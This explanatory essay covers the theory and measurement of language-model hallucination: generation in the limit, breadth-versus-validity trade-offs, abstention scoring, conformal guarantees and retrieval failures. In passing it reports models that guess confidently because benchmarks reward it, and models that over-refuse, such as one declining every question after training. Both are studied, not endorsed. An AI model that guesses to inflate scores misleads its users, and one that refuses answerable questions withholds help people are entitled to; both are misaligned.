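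In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner in this position could eventually name the source and stick to the right answer. He proved that for many lists, even quite simple ones, no learner can. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) use sets of numbers to explain why in *Language Generation in the Limit*. In a simplified version of their example, the candidates are the set of all whole numbers, including the negative ones, and, for every starting point, the set of all whole numbers from that point upwards.

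The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must eventually name "0 upwards", or it would fail if that were the source. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "−1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. Over the whole game, the adversary reveals every whole number, so the right answer was "all whole numbers" from the start, and the learner has given a wrong answer infinitely many times.

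Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the generator must produce a string from the source that the adversary has not yet shown, but doesn't have to name the source. In the example this is easy, since every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6, 7, 8 and all higher numbers. They prove that some algorithm can do the same for every countable list of candidates, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. From some point on, everything the algorithm produces is new and valid.

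On some lists, no new string belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so the general algorithm needs a cleverer rule:

1. At step $t$, take the first $t$ candidates and discard those that do not contain all the examples so far.
2. Call a remaining candidate critical if it lies entirely inside every remaining candidate that comes before it on the list. The critical candidates are then nested, each inside the previous one.
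3. Produce a new string from the last critical candidate, which is the smallest.

The examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that lacks part of the source, and from then on the source is critical. Once the algorithm has also reached the source's place on the list, the last critical candidate is either the source or a part of it, so the output is valid. But the algorithm can never detect that it has reached this stage.

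This is consistent with Das and Srivastava's result that nearly all new statements are false, because their theorem concerns facts without a pattern, and here the list of candidates provides one.

### What the safe generator misses

Suppose the examples so far are 8, 20, 4 and 36, and the source is either the even numbers or the multiples of 4. A generator that produces only new multiples of 4 never makes a mistake, because they are valid in both cases. If the source is the even numbers, however, this generator misses half of them (2, 6, 10 and so on). A generator that can produce any even number misses nothing, but if the source is the multiples of 4, half of its possible outputs are false.

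With two candidates, this loss is temporary. If the source is the even numbers, the adversary must eventually reveal a number such as 6, and the generator can then widen its range. This may take a long time, because the adversary can show a million multiples of 4 first.

With infinitely many candidates, the problem can last forever. In the earlier game with starting points, the safe generator always avoids numbers below the lowest example. If the source is the set of all whole numbers, including the negative ones, it avoids infinitely many valid outputs at every step. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every valid generator must give up breadth in this way, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) takes up that question.

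*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that the trade-off is unavoidable for most lists of interest. A generator is valid at a given stage if every string it could produce is an unseen string from the source, and it has breadth if it could produce every such string. If no learner can identify the languages on a list in Gold's sense, no generator in a very general class, which includes every model that writes one token at a time, can eventually be valid and have breadth for every language on the list.

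For the list of starting points, the proof is almost the same as Gold's. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's range is exactly the unseen numbers from 0 upwards, which must happen if the generator succeeds on that candidate. It then reveals −1, waits for the range to settle again, and continues in this way with −2, −3 and so on. The source is then all whole numbers, and the generator's range has been too narrow infinitely many times. For other lists, Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator with both properties could be turned into a learner that identifies the source, which Gold's theorem rules out. The impossibility still holds if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of strings, provided that its range eventually stops changing.

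The paper summarises its result as "a language model with breadth must hallucinate". Like the diagonal theorems, the result applies only to a generator that must work for every language on the list. A company that knows in advance which of those languages is its source can avoid this limit.

Validity, like hallucination as Xu and colleagues define it, is all-or-nothing. A standard language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, unless its developer cuts off the least likely ones. Without such a cutoff, the model has complete breadth but is not valid, however rarely its output is false.

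The barrier disappears if the generator also sees labelled false examples. In the small case, a generator that learns 6 is not in the source can settle on the multiples of 4. Gold showed that with both kinds of example, a learner can identify the source from any countable list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore describe their theorem as "*not* a dead end" and as a reason to train models further with human feedback.

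### Breadth over time

Whether there is a trade-off depends on how one measures breadth. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei count everything the generator produces during the whole game, instead of what it could produce at one moment. If the adversary jumps from 0 to −5, for example, the generator can go back and produce −4 to −1. For every countable list, they found a generator that eventually stops making mistakes and still produces at least half of the source in the long run. No generator can guarantee more, since the adversary can always reveal the other half first. By this measure, avoiding false outputs does not reduce the breadth a generator can guarantee on countable lists.

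The trade-off returns if the outputs have to arrive on time. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank strings by plausibility and count the $i$-th string only if the generator produces it by step $D(i)$. For some lists of possible sources, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes has its share of strings produced on time fall repeatedly towards zero, however generous the deadlines. The adversary does this by showing examples from a small part of the source for so long that the deadlines for most other strings pass. A cautious generator cannot produce those strings earlier, because they would be false if the small part were the whole source.

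A generator can do much better if it keeps making mistakes, but ever more rarely. Ganju and colleagues prove that such a generator can produce half the source on time while its error rate falls to zero, provided that the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to $i$. If string $i$ is due by step $i^2$, the error rate may fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 per cent after a million steps, or about a thousand mistakes. If the deadlines grow only in proportion to $i$, allowing ever-rarer mistakes is not enough to achieve this coverage.

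They also remark that the older definitions of breadth predict a collapse to a tiny part of the language, a prediction that fits real models' behaviour less and less. That is a good reason not to treat any one definition as the natural one.

### A hierarchy of error rates

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, examine what a generator gains if it may keep making mistakes forever, on up to a share $\beta$ of all steps in the long run. For every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection of languages that some generator can handle at that error rate but none can handle at any lower rate. For some collections, a generator must make infinitely many mistakes, but these can become rare enough that the long-run error rate is zero.

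For the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers, the adversary can make every output of the generator wrong, so no error rate below 1 is achievable. Whenever the generator produces a new number, say 17, the adversary permanently excludes it from the source. The generator can't fall back on numbers it has already seen, because the rules forbid it to repeat an example. This is another diagonal argument, in which the adversary constructs the source to exclude the generator's own outputs.

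Permitting more error does not always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection on which a generator can eventually stop making mistakes but produces a vanishing share of the source, and no amount of permitted error raises that share.

Their hierarchy of error rates exists only for uncountable collections of languages, which are too large to number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees a generator that makes finitely many mistakes for any countable collection. A collection is countable if a program can recognise each of its languages, because programs can be numbered. The hierarchy therefore requires languages that no program can recognise, and it gives no reason to expect a minimum error rate on an ordinary task.

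### Four properties that cannot hold together

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, uses the way a model combines its internal parts to derive a different kind of trade-off. Karpowicz treats these parts, such as a transformer's attention heads (which select information from earlier tokens), as bidders in an auction. According to the theorem, no model can have all four of the following properties on questions that require combining different pieces of knowledge.

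| Property | What the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Each part does best by reporting the knowledge it holds |
| Semantic information conservation | The parts' "information contributions" add up to zero |
| Relevant knowledge revelation | No part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part |
| Knowledge-constrained optimality | The answer is as close to the truth as the available knowledge allows |

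The first proof uses a theorem from auction theory. If an auction rewards honest bids and always selects the best outcome, its rules largely determine what each bidder pays, and the payments generally do not add up to zero. Karpowicz equates these payments with information contributions, so the contributions generally do not add up to zero either, which violates conservation.

The weak point is the link between conservation and false statements. In the second proof, each part gives a probability for every possible answer, and the model averages them. If one part gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent and another gives it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent. That average has a logarithmic score of −0.69, while the two separate scores average −1.20 (higher is better). Karpowicz counts the gap of 0.51 as a violation of conservation, but it means the combined prediction scored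 better than its parts did on average.

The third proof concerns transformers, which add the heads' scores for each word before converting them into probabilities. Karpowicz gives the example of a tiny model continuing "The quick brown". One head gives "fox" a probability of 48 per cent and the other about 15 per cent. The model as a whole gives it 38 per cent, which is more than the heads' average of 31 per cent. Karpowicz therefore calls the prediction a lucky hallucination, though most users would call it correct.

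Confidence higher than the average of two sources can be justified. If two independent medical tests each raise the probability of a disease from 50 to 80 per cent, together they raise it to 94 per cent. Adding scores is the correct rule for independent evidence, while averaging makes sense if one of the two sources is right and nobody knows which.

The gap that Karpowicz proposes as a measurable sign of hallucination is about 1.9 in this example. The same formula gives a gap of about 1.8 for two heads that assign identical, nearly uniform probabilities to the model's six words. Nearly all of the 1.9 therefore comes from the size of the vocabulary, not from disagreement between heads or false confidence.

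Karpowicz's opening example also shows how much the definitions differ from ordinary usage. A model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended. A reply stating exactly that would be true and would use all the information the model has. Karpowicz objects that users may find such a reply irritating. The theorem may describe real tensions between goals, but it does not establish that a model must produce false outputs, and it provides no error rate. Karpowicz accepts that a low enough rate could make a system fit for practical use.

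### When a narrow range is enough

Many deployed systems need very little breadth. An assistant that confirms orders can reuse the same five approved sentences. It misses almost every valid way of confirming an order, but customers are no worse off. Breadth matters more for a tool that suggests product names or new chemical compounds, which is of little use if it repeats a few safe ideas.

A system that answers questions also cannot choose what to write about. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their game to include prompts that the generator must complete. It can still succeed eventually if every prompt has arbitrarily long valid completions in every candidate language, but a fixed number of examples may no longer be enough, even with two candidates. In their example, both candidates contain all strings that begin with "a", but one also contains the odd-length strings that begin with "b",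 and the other contains the even-length ones. After a million examples that begin with "a", the generator still has no safe way to complete the prompt "b".

The parts manufacturer's assistant is in a similar position if it has seen only examples about bolts and a customer asks about a washer. It needs to give only one correct answer, however narrowly worded, but that answer has to be about the washer. The manufacturer can avoid this difficulty because it has the full catalogue, so the assistant does not need to infer the diameters from examples.

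## Declining to answer

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, as long as the ground truth function accepts that reply, but it is useless. If a model is allowed to decline, its error rate means little without its coverage, the share of questions to which it gives a definite answer.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can make no errors and still be of some use. Their example answers the questions it can handle with a database and a calculator, and declines all others. Their lower bound on errors applies only to calibrated base models, so it does not explain why chatbots still guess so often.

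### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks lead developers to favour models that guess over models that decline to answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. The best guess therefore has a higher expected score than declining, however unsure the model is. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and finished models.

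"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, and a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that contains hallucinations.

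Their remedy is to penalise errors. A correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and an error scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering is worthwhile only above the chosen confidence. The table applies the rule to an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right.

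| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT used to have them. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be written into the question itself, and that existing benchmarks should adopt this rule. No single confidence threshold suits every use, and without the penalty in the question, a model has no basis for setting how cautious to be.

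The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how errors are scored. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent incorrectly, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining scores 0, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, averaging −0.05 points per question to o4-mini's −0.56.

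With a prompt stating that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5 per cent of questions. Correct answers rose to 21.8 per cent of the total and wrong answers to 76.7 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

The scoring argument proves that guessing maximises the score on most benchmarks, but not that benchmarks are the main reason chatbots guess. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that a developer can accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors. Still, most benchmarks do give developers an incentive to build models that guess, and changing a scoring rule takes little effort.

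### What an error-free system cannot cover

For some kinds of question, even a perfectly designed system must sometimes abstain to avoid ever being wrong. Imamura considers systems that reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to every question in finite time. Let $A$ be a set of questions whose right answer is yes, and $B$ a set whose right answer is no. A system is supposed to answer every question in both sets correctly, and it may abstain on everything else.

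Suppose that some system $F$ manages this, and let $S_F$ be the set of all questions to which it replies "yes". Then $S_F$ contains all of $A$ and nothing from $B$:

$$A \subseteq S_F \quad\text{and}\quad S_F \cap B = \varnothing.$$

Mathematicians call such a set a separator. If $F$ is computable, its separator is too, because a program can check whether a question belongs to $S_F$ by running $F$ and seeing whether the answer is "yes". But some pairs of sets have no computable separator, so no computable system can answer all the questions in such a pair correctly, whatever it does with the other questions.

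A textbook example shows how a pair can be inseparable. Let $A$ contain the programs that print 1 when they receive their own code as input, and $B$ those that print 0. The question about each program is whether it prints 1. Given any candidate system $F$, a programmer can write a program $D$ that passes its input to $F$, prints 0 if $F$ replies "yes", and prints 1 if $F$ replies "no" or "abstain". Now run $D$ on its own code:

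- If $F$ says "yes" about $D$, then $D$ prints 0, so the right answer was no.
- If $F$ says "no" or abstains, then $D$ prints 1, so the right answer was yes and $F$ should have given it.

Abstaining does not rescue $F$, because it puts $D$ into $A$, where $F$ has to answer.

Imamura's own example uses a consistent set of mathematical axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Some statements are provable from these axioms, some are refutable (their negations are provable), and some are neither. No computable system can say "yes" to every provable statement, "no" to every refutable one, and abstain on the rest, because the provable and the refutable statements are inseparable. Each step of a program's run can be proved from axioms this strong, so the statement that $D$ prints 1 is provable if it does and refutable if $D$ prints 0.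 A system that recognised all provable and refutable statements could therefore separate the programs in the textbook example too.

A program can get close by searching through all possible proofs, outputting "yes" when it finds a proof and "no" when it finds a refutation. It never makes a mistake and eventually answers for every statement that the axioms prove or refute, but it searches forever on the others. Imamura does not count an endless search as abstention. He also shows that for certain harder pairs of sets, even a system that may run forever must fail.

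If a system abstains when it finds no proof within a fixed number of steps, it always replies and is never wrong. It misses statements whose proofs are too long, but raising the limit lets it settle more of them. No such system is the best possible, because storing the answer to a provable statement it misses would improve it. Imamura's theorem therefore rules out complete coverage but does not quantify how much coverage is possible, and the missed statements may be ones that nobody would ever ask about.

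The obstruction does not arise for a finite list such as the parts catalogue, or when the axioms form a decidable theory, in which an algorithm can settle whether any given statement is provable. Besides arithmetic with addition alone, Imamura mentions the theory of real closed fields, which covers statements about adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers. His contribution is to express the limits on abstaining systems as a separation problem, and he claims no new theorem of computability theory.

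### Error against coverage

Most users do not need zero errors, and those who accept a few can choose how much coverage (the share of questions answered) to give up for accuracy. In this approach, called selective prediction, the system gives each answer a confidence score and declines to answer when the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are reliable, also lowers the share of given answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots that share against coverage for every threshold.

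Suppose the parts manufacturer's assistant receives 1,000 questions, grouped by confidence score. It would answer 99 per cent of the 500 high-confidence questions correctly, 90 per cent of the 300 medium-confidence ones and 50 per cent of the 200 low-confidence ones.

| Questions it answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Errors among its answers | Errors among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
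| High and medium | 80% | 35 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| All | 100% | 135 | 13.5% | 13.5% |

The last two columns are both called error rates, and publications do not always specify which one they mean. A customer who has just received an answer cares about the error rate among answers. The error rate among all questions can be low simply because the assistant rarely answers.

The shape of the curve depends on how well the scores rank the answers. If the scores were random, the assistant would be wrong in about 13.5 per cent of its answers at any coverage. Scores can rank answers well without being calibrated, since halving every score leaves the order unchanged, but calibration matters for choosing the threshold. In 1970, C. K. Chow showed that the best rule for this trade-off in pattern recognition is to answer whenever the probability of being right exceeds a fixed level, such as Kalai and colleagues'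 $t$. With $t = 0.75$, the assistant should answer the high and medium groups and decline the low one.

Confidence scores can come from the model's own probabilities, from agreement between repeated answers, or from whether a document search found anything. Each can fail in its own way. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a filter that combined agreement between answers, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. On ten questions where two supplied sources contradicted each other, the filter let through seven unwarranted answers from each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model had consistently followed one source, so its answers looked reliable. Telling the models to abstain when evidence was insufficient removed those errors, but it also made each model decline one of ten answerable questions. The test had only 50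 questions and used older models, so it shows how such failures can happen but is weak evidence of how common they are.

### Conformal guarantees

A developer can turn an unreliable confidence score into a guarantee by using a sample of questions whose answers people have checked. The method belongs to a family of techniques called conformal prediction. Let $n$ be the number of checked questions, $\alpha$ the highest acceptable error rate, and $E(\lambda)$ the number of checked questions that the system would answer wrongly with threshold $\lambda$. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

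$$\frac{E(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha.$$

The probability that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most $\alpha$.

With 999 checked questions and a limit of 2 per cent, the manufacturer would raise the threshold until the assistant gave at most 19 wrong answers. Add the next customer's question, and at most 20 of the 1,000 questions can get a wrong answer. If the new question is no different in kind from the others, it is as likely as any of them to be one of those 20, so the chance is at most 2 per cent. (The full proof has to allow for the fact that the threshold depends on the first 999 questions.)

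This works for any model and any score, because a bad score only forces the threshold up. However, it does not guarantee any level of coverage. If the assistant is poor or its scores are uninformative, the only threshold that qualifies may be one at which it declines everything.

The guarantee assumes only that the checked questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This is true when all of them are independent draws from the same source. If the manufacturer launches a new range of washers and customers start asking about those, the old sample no longer represents the new questions and the guarantee no longer holds. Bowen Xu finds the same weakness in theorems that assume a closed world.

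Even when the assumption holds, the 2 per cent is an average over all questions and over the possible samples. The assistant could be wrong about washers 20 per cent of the time if washers make up a tenth of the questions and it never errs on the rest. The 2 per cent is also a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines, so if it answers only 10 per cent of them, a fifth of its answers could be wrong. A developer who needs a limit for each product group, or for the answers alone, needs a different procedure and usually more checked questions.

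None of this conflicts with Imamura's theorem, which applies to systems that are never wrong and must answer everything in both sets. A conformal guarantee allows some errors and does not require the system to answer any minimum share of questions.

### Training a model to decline

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried to train the model itself to decide when to decline. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and declining earned a reward $r$ that they varied. A model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$, the break-even confidence in the table. The results are for Qwen-3-4B, a small open-weight model.

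| Reward for declining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 29% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 18% |

The trained versions show the expected trade-off. At a reward of −0.5, the model never declined, which makes sense because a random guess among four options has a 25 per cent chance of being right.

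Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without severely lowering accuracy. Relative to the untrained model, however, training with a reward of 0 reduced right answers by about ten points and left the number of errors almost unchanged, while a reward of 0.3 reduced right and wrong answers by 17 points each. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, declined every question at a reward of 0.3.

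Open-ended mathematics problems were harder because Granite hardly ever declined one on its own, so the training had almost no refusals to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first taught it to decline, using examples where "I don't know" replaced the correct answer. When they made these replacements at random, the model ended up getting 35 per cent of the problems right and 26 per cent wrong, and declining 39 per cent. When they instead made them on questions the model had previously got wrong, it declined slightly more often, but 61 per cent of the answers it did give were wrong, compared with 54 per cent before any training. They suspect that this version had seen too many refusals. More abstention doesn't help if the model declines questions it would have answered correctly.

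Part of the difficulty may lie in how models decide whether to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before writing its first token, a model computes a score for every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score of any token that begins a refusal from the highest score of any other token. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases.

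On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for the best model to 41 per cent for the worst. The difference still helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81 per cent of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues then found that typically about 5 per cent of each network's parts influence this decision. Those in the earlier layers push towards answering, and those in later layers push against it, often too weakly. Strengthening the pro-answering parts tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but strengthening the pro-abstaining parts even a thousandfold hardly reduced unwarranted answers. A small classifier that read the activity of these parts was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning,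 and cut unnecessary refusals by a factor of 2.5.

They describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the models already contain signals that a question is unanswerable. The classifier's success partly supports this. But no one can answer a question when the document it depends on is missing, whereas a model asked for an obscure birthday has to recognise a gap in its own memory, which may be a different skill.

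### Error rates on factual questions

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way of declining on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and replies "I don't know" if they don't. The shares below are calculated from their published scores for runs in February 2026 and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

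| Model | Right / wrong / declined | The same with the agreement check | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1% | 61 / 9 / 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7% | 42 / 14 / 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4% | 36 / 15 / 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33% | 34 / 20 / 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for each right answer it removed. That is a net gain if a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good, but all four models give fewer right answers, so their accuracy falls and they would rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard. The check cannot catch an error that a model repeats, and many errors remained.

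The models also adjusted poorly to the penalty for wrong answers. When the question stated the scoring rule, they declined more often as the threshold rose in nearly every case, but still not often enough. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests more recent models on AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions from six fields. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. A model scores 0 if it gives as many right answers as wrong ones, or if it always declines. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above 0 when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, and Gemini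 3 Pro led with 13.

In the standings that include models released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Scores have risen a lot since 2025, though they may not be strictly comparable because the benchmark has moved to version 1.1. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67 per cent. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9 per cent without a full answer. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy is not among the top three, so its narrow lead must come from making fewer errors.

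The most accurate model does not always have the highest index. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 per cent, but an index of 20. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 37 per cent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest index at the time, 33.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures above imply a rate of roughly 73 per cent, even though it is wrong on only about a quarter of all questions. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 1 per cent, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A small model may more easily identify the questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model that can't process Māori can decline it, while a model with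 limited Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. But a program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the 1 per cent does not show how many questions MiniCPM5-1B can answer.

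## What retrieval and tools change

A model that declines to answer avoids a false statement, but the customer still doesn't know the thread diameter. Retrieval can supply it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents or records when the question arrives and gives them to the model as context, so the model can take facts from them instead of relying on its training or guessing.

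Xu and colleagues write that their Theorem 3, under which every model errs on some function, is "inapplicable" to systems that use retrieval or tools, because the model then receives information about the ground truth function from sources other than training examples. They mention search engines, calculators and code interpreters as such sources.

### Does the theorem cover a model with a database?

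For a fixed database, it does. Let $D$ be the database and $R(s, D)$ the passages that the search program returns for question $s$. The whole system is the map

$$h_D(s) = h\big(s, R(s, D)\big).$$

The database is finite and the search is a program, so this map is computable and counts as a language model under the paper's definition. The diagonal argument therefore constructs a function on which it errs. An assistant whose database lists part 7731 as 8 mm is wrong according to the imaginary catalogue that lists it as 9 mm, and so is one without a database.

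Adding entries over time doesn't change this if each entry is a question with its correct answer. The system with $i$ stored entries is then a model in training state $i$, and Theorem 3 covers all such states.

But an entry can also be a general rule or a program, and somebody who already knows the ground truth function can write the database to fit it. For computable functions, one system is then enough:

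$$\exists h\ \forall f\ \exists D:\ h_D \text{ is always right on } f.$$

To see why, let $h$ be a system that treats its database as a program and runs it on the question, and let $D$ be a program that computes $f$. With $D$ as its database, $h$ computes $f$. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because somebody chooses the database after the function. That is the usual order in practice, since the manufacturer has a catalogue before it builds a database. If it later changes part 7731 to 9 mm, it can edit one entry without retraining the model.

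Xu and colleagues are wrong if they mean that a model with a given database has no hostile function, but they are right that outside information can remove errors on a chosen function. Somebody still has to know that function and write it down. The manufacturer has done so for its parts, but nobody can do it for every question a general chatbot might receive. Xu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether the approach scales to real-world tasks.

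### An oracle that is right by definition

Shi and colleagues make a stronger claim for retrieval, calling it an "absolute escape" from hallucination. They model the database as an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers every question of a certain kind correctly in one step. According to their theorem, there is a ground truth function on which every standard model errs and a model with an oracle never does.

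The second half is true by definition. The proof takes the oracle's answers as the ground truth, and the model copies them.

The first half has a gap, because the proof builds an oracle that contradicts one given model, but the theorem needs a single function that every model gets wrong. The halting problem would fill the gap because no program can solve it, but for the same reason no program can serve as an oracle for it. A real retrieval system uses a program to search a finite document collection that may contain mistakes, so it is one of the standard models that must err under the theorem.

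Their experiment is more realistic. They asked a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, 1,000 questions about invented scientific facts, which it could not have learned in training. With retrieval, it answered 98.6 per cent correctly, which still leaves about 14 errors where an oracle would have made none. When the data contained 15 per cent noise, accuracy fell to 76.5 per cent.

### Where a retrieval system fails

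A retrieval system has to formulate a query, search for documents, select the ones that apply, read them correctly and cite them for the right claims. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tests three legal research products and gives examples of failures at every step.

| Step | Failure in a legal research tool |
|---|---|
| Query | Asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, the tool retrieved documents about dismissal in bankruptcy and patent cases. The underlying issue was negligence. |
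| Search | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", the tool found a definition of moral turpitude, an unrelated term. |
| Selection | Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, the tool used a case about tax court deadlines. |
| Reading | The tool attributed to a court a position that the court had only described as the defendant's. |
| Citation | Asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, the tool cited a real case by a different judge. |

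Assigning these errors to steps is partly guesswork, because outsiders can see which documents such a product retrieved but not which passages the model received. Several steps can also fail at once. In the last example, the search probably matched the invented judge's name to that of a party in the case, and the model then attributed the case to the judge.

Citation failures are easy to miss because the cited source exists. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited the same famous case in every answer would also meet that standard. They also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out cases marked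 as overruled. If so, lawyers could not easily check the claims most likely to be false.

### Adding up the errors

The first three steps determine whether the model receives the right document. If the query is right 97 per cent of the time, the search then succeeds 96 per cent of the time, and selection keeps the document 97 per cent of the time, the model receives it for about 90 per cent of questions.

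Let $r$ be this probability, $e_1$ the error rate when the model has the document, and $e_0$ the error rate when it doesn't. The total is

$$\mathrm{err} = r\,e_1 + (1-r)\,e_0.$$

With $r = 0.9$, $e_1 = 0.04$ and $e_0 = 0.5$, the error rate is $0.036 + 0.05 = 0.086$, or 8.6 per cent. More than half of the errors come from the 10 per cent of questions for which the system missed the document.

If the model detects 80 per cent of the misses and gives no answer to those questions, only 2 per cent of all questions get an answer without the right document. Half of those answers are wrong, so the total error rate falls to $0.036 + 0.01 = 0.046$, or 4.6 per cent. The table compares this with other improvements.

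| System | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6% | 0% | 91.4% |
| Finds the document 95% of the time | 6.3% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Makes half as many reading errors | 6.8% | 0% | 93.2% |
| Declines on 80% of misses | 4.6% | 8% | 87.4% |
| All three changes | 2.4% | 4% | 93.6% |

Even perfect search would leave an error rate of 4 per cent, because the model sometimes misreads the right document. Of the three single changes, declining to answer reduces errors the most, but it also loses some right answers. Ordinary grading therefore still rewards a guess when a search fails, as Kalai and colleagues note.

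The calculation assumes that a model can tell when it lacks the right document. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied this by separating questions that could be answered from the retrieved text from those that could not. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to determine Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, unless the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

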